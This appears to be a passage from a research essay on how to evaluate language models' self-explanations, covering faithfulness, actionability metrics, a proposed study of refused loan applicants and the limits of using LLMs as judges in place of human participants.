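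They suggest three uses for a language model's skill at giving reasons. It could put the results of an attribution method into plain language, with a verification step to catch distortions. It could give arguments to someone making a decision. Or several models could argue different positions, so that people consider more of them before deciding. For the second use, they want readers to evaluate self-explanations as arguments rather than treat them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

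This proposal doesn't fit the claim about safety. If the system only supplies arguments, it has made no diagnosis for them to be faithful to. Even if it has made one, Fok and Weld's point about verifiability applies. A doctor who can check the argument against the scan can act on it, regardless of what led the model to its diagnosis. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee safety either, since an explanation can be faithful to bad reasoning.

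The claim does hold when the action depends on how the model works. An applicant who pays off a debt because an explanation gave it as the reason for refusal will have wasted the effort if the model refused because of the postcode. A defensible, narrower claim is that nobody can safely act on a false statement about a model if the action relies on that statement. This covers the first use and Herrewijnen and colleagues' suggestion that self-explanations could help people audit and contest automated decisions.

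Some cases are mixed. A doctor without time to check every point may give a diagnosis extra weight because the model seems to have reasoned well, which is an inference about the model. The interface warning Sarkar proposed might prevent this, but a study should test whether readers notice it.

Researchers often measure actionability by asking for opinions. *HELM* (2026), a framework for recommender systems, relies mainly on experts' ratings, on a five-point scale, of qualities such as whether an explanation helps users take the next step. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, define it by what people do and what they gain:

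$$M_{\text{action}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Follows} \times \text{Benefit}\bigr]$$

*Follows* is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 if not, *Benefit* is what they gain by taking it, and 𝔼 is the average over people. Suppose one explanation persuades 80 of 100 refused applicants to pay off some debt, and 20 of them then get the loan. Another persuades 50, and 40 of them get the loan. If a loan counts as a benefit of 1, the first explanation scores 0.20 and the second 0.40. The first leaves 60 people who repaid a debt and still have no loan, compared with 10 for the second. The score does not include these people's costs unless the researcher counts them as a negative benefit.

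In their experiment on this measure, Kenny and colleagues asked only how willing someone would be to follow the advice, and treated the benefit as constant. Their framework covers four other purposes: improving a model, teaching people, calibrating reliance and increasing engagement with a system. Increasing engagement can conflict with the other purposes. For example, an explanation that persuades people to watch more recommended films scores well on engagement even if they dislike the films. Kenny and colleagues don't list contesting a decision as a purpose, but they accept that there may be more purposes.

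### A table of measures

Combining these proposals with the tests in earlier sections gives eight qualities to measure.

| Quality | Question it answers | Who or what to test | Instrument | Comparison | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons determine the output? | The model | Edit both stated and unstated causes, and rerun the model many times | Edits that shouldn't matter | The text blames debt, but the postcode caused the refusal |
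| Truthfulness | Are the claims about the case correct? | The text, with a checker who has the records or knows the subject | Claim-by-claim check | The application form or a trusted source | "Half your income" when the true figure is a fifth |
| Comprehensibility | Do readers take from the text what it states? | Intended readers | Questions about the content, including the direction of each effect | The same content as raw scores | Readers think a long time in one job counted against them |
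| Simulatability | Can readers predict the model's other outputs? | Intended readers | Predictions for changed inputs | No explanation, and another model's explanation | Readers expect an approval and the model refuses again |
| Plausibility | How convincing is the text? | Lay readers and experts, separately | Ratings for right and wrong outputs, separately | The same outputs without an explanation | Wrong answers seem as well supported as right ones |
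| Appropriate reliance | Do people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones? | The people who make the decision | Both acceptance rates | No explanation, and placebic text | The text makes people accept everything more often |
| Checkability | Can readers find an error in the text? | The same people, with their usual time and sources | Planted errors, false alarms and time taken | Sound versions of the same text | Readers miss a false step, or need longer than the task itself would take |
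| Actionability | Do readers take a step that works? | The people who have to act | The chosen action and its result | No explanation, and standard advice | An applicant repays the debt for nothing |

A researcher should measure comprehensibility before drawing conclusions from simulatability. If people predict the model's behaviour badly, the explanation may be inaccurate, or they may have misread an accurate one, and these problems need different fixes.

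An evaluation for developers who are looking for faults needs to measure faithfulness first, because an explanation that gives a false cause leads to the wrong repair. It then needs to test whether developers find faults that researchers have planted, and finally whether the repaired model works better. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment that included this final test, in which 70 healthcare professionals each used one of three explanation dashboards to edit a model's training data. The researchers judged the dashboards by the accuracy of the retrained models, and the one that combined information about the data with information about the model did best.

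For a clinician deciding on a patient's treatment, the order is different. The evaluation should first check that the explanation's claims about the patient are true and quick to verify, then measure the clinician's acceptance of right and wrong advice. Faithfulness still matters, but mostly to whoever approves the system. A clinician may read a sound argument for sending a pneumonia patient home and never learn that the model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk. The hospital should find that out before any clinician uses the model.

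Reliance hardly applies to an applicant contesting a refusal, since the applicant can't simply reject the decision. The evaluation has to measure faithfulness first, including whether the explanation leaves out causes of the refusal, then comprehensibility and whether the applicant can raise a valid objection. If the applicant only wants to reapply, the evaluation needs to measure actionability much earlier. An applicant who learns that the model refused them because of their age has strong grounds for a complaint, but the information doesn't help with their next application.

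### Instruments that carry over from feature-based research

Many of the instruments in the table already exist. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, most often feature attributions. Several of the tasks it describes work equally well for text explanations. Researchers can ask people whether more debt makes approval less likely, have them change an application until the model approves it, or ask them when the model is likely to be wrong. Researchers can also measure the time taken and use NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

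Other instruments need changes. Researchers who use forward simulation have to account for explanations that give away the model's answer. Those who count how often people agree with the model have to separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. If an explanation names features, asking people which ones the model used tests only their reading, so the correct answers have to come from experiments on the model.

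Rong and colleagues found that explanations generally made people think they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their tested understanding. In one study they cite, people consistently rated their understanding lower after being asked to apply it. Another found differences between explanations when people had to change the model's output, but not when they had to predict it (forward simulation). One task is therefore rarely enough to evaluate an explanation. Rong and colleagues also recommend including a condition with no explanation, because researchers who only compare explanations with each other can't tell whether any of them helped.

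### A study of refused loan applicants

Suppose a language model decides on loan applications with six fields: income, debt, years in the current job, missed payments, amount requested and postcode. Researchers have trained it to penalise some postcodes, so they know one of its faults. They run each application many times and keep only those that the model almost always refuses. In half of these, changing the postcode alone reverses the refusal. They fix each decision before requesting an explanation, because the request could change the decision.

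Participants are people who have recently applied for credit. Each plays the applicant in eight cases, four of which involve the postcode fault, and sees one of the following with each refusal:

- no explanation
- raw scores for all six fields from an attribution method
- a template that puts the same six scores into sentences
- a post-hoc rationale by the lender's model
- an explanation by a model from another family, which receives the application, the decision and the same instructions
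- placebic text, such as "We assessed the details of your application against our lending criteria and declined it because it did not meet them", extended to match the self-explanation's length

Each participant stays in one condition, because what they learn about the lender from a good explanation would affect their answers in later conditions. After each refusal, participants predict the model's decision on two changed applications, one with less debt and one with a different postcode. They then choose one change from a priced list to make before reapplying. Every application has at least one affordable change that would work and several that wouldn't, and the researchers run the model on the changed application to see whether it approves the loan. Finally, participants decide whether to appeal. An appeal is justified if the postcode caused the refusal, and participants lose part of their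 bonus if they make an unjustified one.

| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Raw scores against no explanation | The value of the scores |
| Template against raw scores | Sentences instead of numbers, with the same content |
| Placebic text against no explanation | The effect of having something to read |
| Self-explanation against placebic text | The effect of specific content, with length held equal |
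| Self-explanation against another model's explanation | What the lender's model adds to a competent outsider's guess |
| Self-explanation against template | Which is more useful in practice, though source, content and wording all differ |

The fifth contrast is especially informative in the postcode cases. An outside model with general knowledge of lending can infer that debt mattered, but that knowledge gives little indication that this lender's decisions depended on postcodes. If the lender's own explanation is no better than the outside model's in these cases, it probably reveals nothing about the fault. If the raw scores lead to more justified appeals than the self-explanation does, the self-explanation, however fluent, has left out what the applicant most needed to know. The placebic condition matters most for confidence, because mismatched text seemed to raise the confidence of Lukassen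 and colleagues' LLM judges about as much as genuine text did.

Such a study has to be large. Suppose 40 per cent of participants' changes succeed with one explanation and 50 per cent with another. Detecting that difference 80 per cent of the time, after a Bonferroni correction for six contrasts, takes about 593 independent choices per condition. But each person makes eight choices, which aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 1,009 choices per condition. That takes 127 people per condition and 762 in total. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, designs of this kind ranged from around 30 participants to 1,250 for five conditions.

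### Problems that text adds

An attribution method gives roughly the same scores each time, but a language model can explain one refusal in many ways. If a researcher picks the best version, the study tests the researcher's judgement as much as the model. It would be better to generate, say, five explanations per refusal, assign them to participants at random, and report how much the results vary between them. It would also be better to vary the prompt and report that variation. "Explain your decision" and "Help the applicant understand what to do next" may produce texts with different content, so a result from one prompt doesn't establish how well the model explains itself in general.

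In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), explanations with more words also got higher ratings from people (a correlation of 0.46) and from language models (0.51). This isn't necessarily a bias, because longer texts may contain more useful information. The loan study can separate the effect of length from that of useful information by matching the length of the placebic text to the self-explanation, and by giving both models the same word limit.

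The choice of readers can reverse a result. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts'. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, 18 of the 28 student volunteers gave themselves the highest rating for familiarity with language models, so the results may not apply to people who have never used one.

Ratings are easy to collect but can easily be overinterpreted. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people compared highlighted words with language models' explanations for identifying fake reviews. They preferred the language models' explanations on all six qualities, by 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations. These large effects don't show that anyone identified more fake reviews. In *Grounded but Misleading* (2026), participants rated how well security explanations seemed to be supported by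 evidence, without seeing the evidence the detector had produced. This deliberately tested whether a text can create a false impression of evidence, so the ratings measure plausibility. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both ratings and behaviour because they often diverge.

Participants may also be able to do the task without help. Almost everyone knows that less debt improves a loan application, so an explanation that mentions debt can do little to improve their predictions. A pilot study without explanations can identify cases that are neither too easy nor too hard. The problem is worse when a language model takes the participant's place. Kenny and colleagues left the task of classifying short biographies out of their main analysis because language models did it so well without advice that explanations could hardly help.

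### Language models in place of people

In a study, a language model can replace the participants who do the task or the raters who score the text. Kenny and colleagues adapted five earlier studies of people and tested whether 14 models would reproduce the main results, which mostly meant ranking the explanations in the same order as people did. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 mini did best, with 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, with 0.31.

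That average is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three of the six possible rankings of three conditions have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct order, so random guessing would do that well half the time. A fourth study, about advice to refused loan applicants, measured whether models, like people, were less willing to follow costlier advice, but didn't compare the models' ratings with people's. Results also varied between studies for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human order exactly in two studies and had a correlation of −0.50 in another.

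Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive. Let *μ* be the human average for an explanation and *ε* the model's error in estimating it. The model is certain to put explanations *i* and *j* in the right order if

$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A language model's estimates of how well people perform with different explanations can be inaccurate and still rank the explanations correctly, provided that the errors are similar for each. The errors may differ, however, because the model may overrate fluent text. Suppose people succeed 55 per cent of the time with a template and 50 per cent with a self-explanation. If the model overestimates the template by 10 points and the self-explanation by 20, it will score them at 65 and 70 per cent and rank the worse explanation higher.

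*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people. Across four text explanations and eight qualities, the average ratings correlated at 0.69. This figure combines differences between explanations with differences between qualities. GPT-5.4 generally rated clarity much higher than transparency, and if people did the same, the correlation would be high even if GPT-5.4 couldn't tell which of two explanations was clearer. Within a single quality, the correlations ranged from −0.89 for actionability to 1.00 for perceived simplicity and transparency, but none of them is reliable because each is based on only four explanations.

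GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a deletion test (−0.13). The prompt named the explanation method, so the ratings may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, and its ratings were generally lowest when it answered as an end user. The comparison with people combined all four roles, so it doesn't show whether real end users would agree.

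A framework that uses LLM judges has to measure their agreement with people, because judges can agree with each other without matching human ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two judges ranked the trustworthiness of self-explanations almost identically (a correlation of 0.94), but no judge's ratings correlated significantly with those in the user study. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLM judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on whether highlighted passages from human rights cases were sufficient, and even that result was unreliable because it came from only 30 documents.

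Some disagreements between LLM judges and people follow a pattern. The judge in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) marked down interpretations that went beyond an interview's literal wording, even when people considered them accurate, and gave full marks to others that closely followed the wording but added little. Such a judge would favour an explanation that repeated the application form over one that identified what mattered in it.

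Running an LLM judge repeatedly doesn't create a varied group of readers either. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people labelled explanations of software failures, and each LLM judge labelled every explanation 12 times. The repeated labels show how consistent a judge is, while the human labels also reflect differences between readers. In the study of recommender systems, people disagreed with each other substantially more than the language models did. An average from LLM judges can therefore look precise while hiding that an explanation works for some readers and confuses others.

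LLM judges are still useful for preparing a study. In the loan example, they could compare each factual claim with the application form, find ambiguous questions, and help reduce 20 prompts to the three most worth testing on people. Kenny and colleagues also recommend them as a complement to user studies. They found that 100 samples recovered 93 per cent of the orderings that a model gave with all its data. This result helps in deciding how many samples to collect, but it does not show whether people would give the same order. Testing that requires a human sample from the same study and a separate comparison for each quality the judge is supposed to measure.
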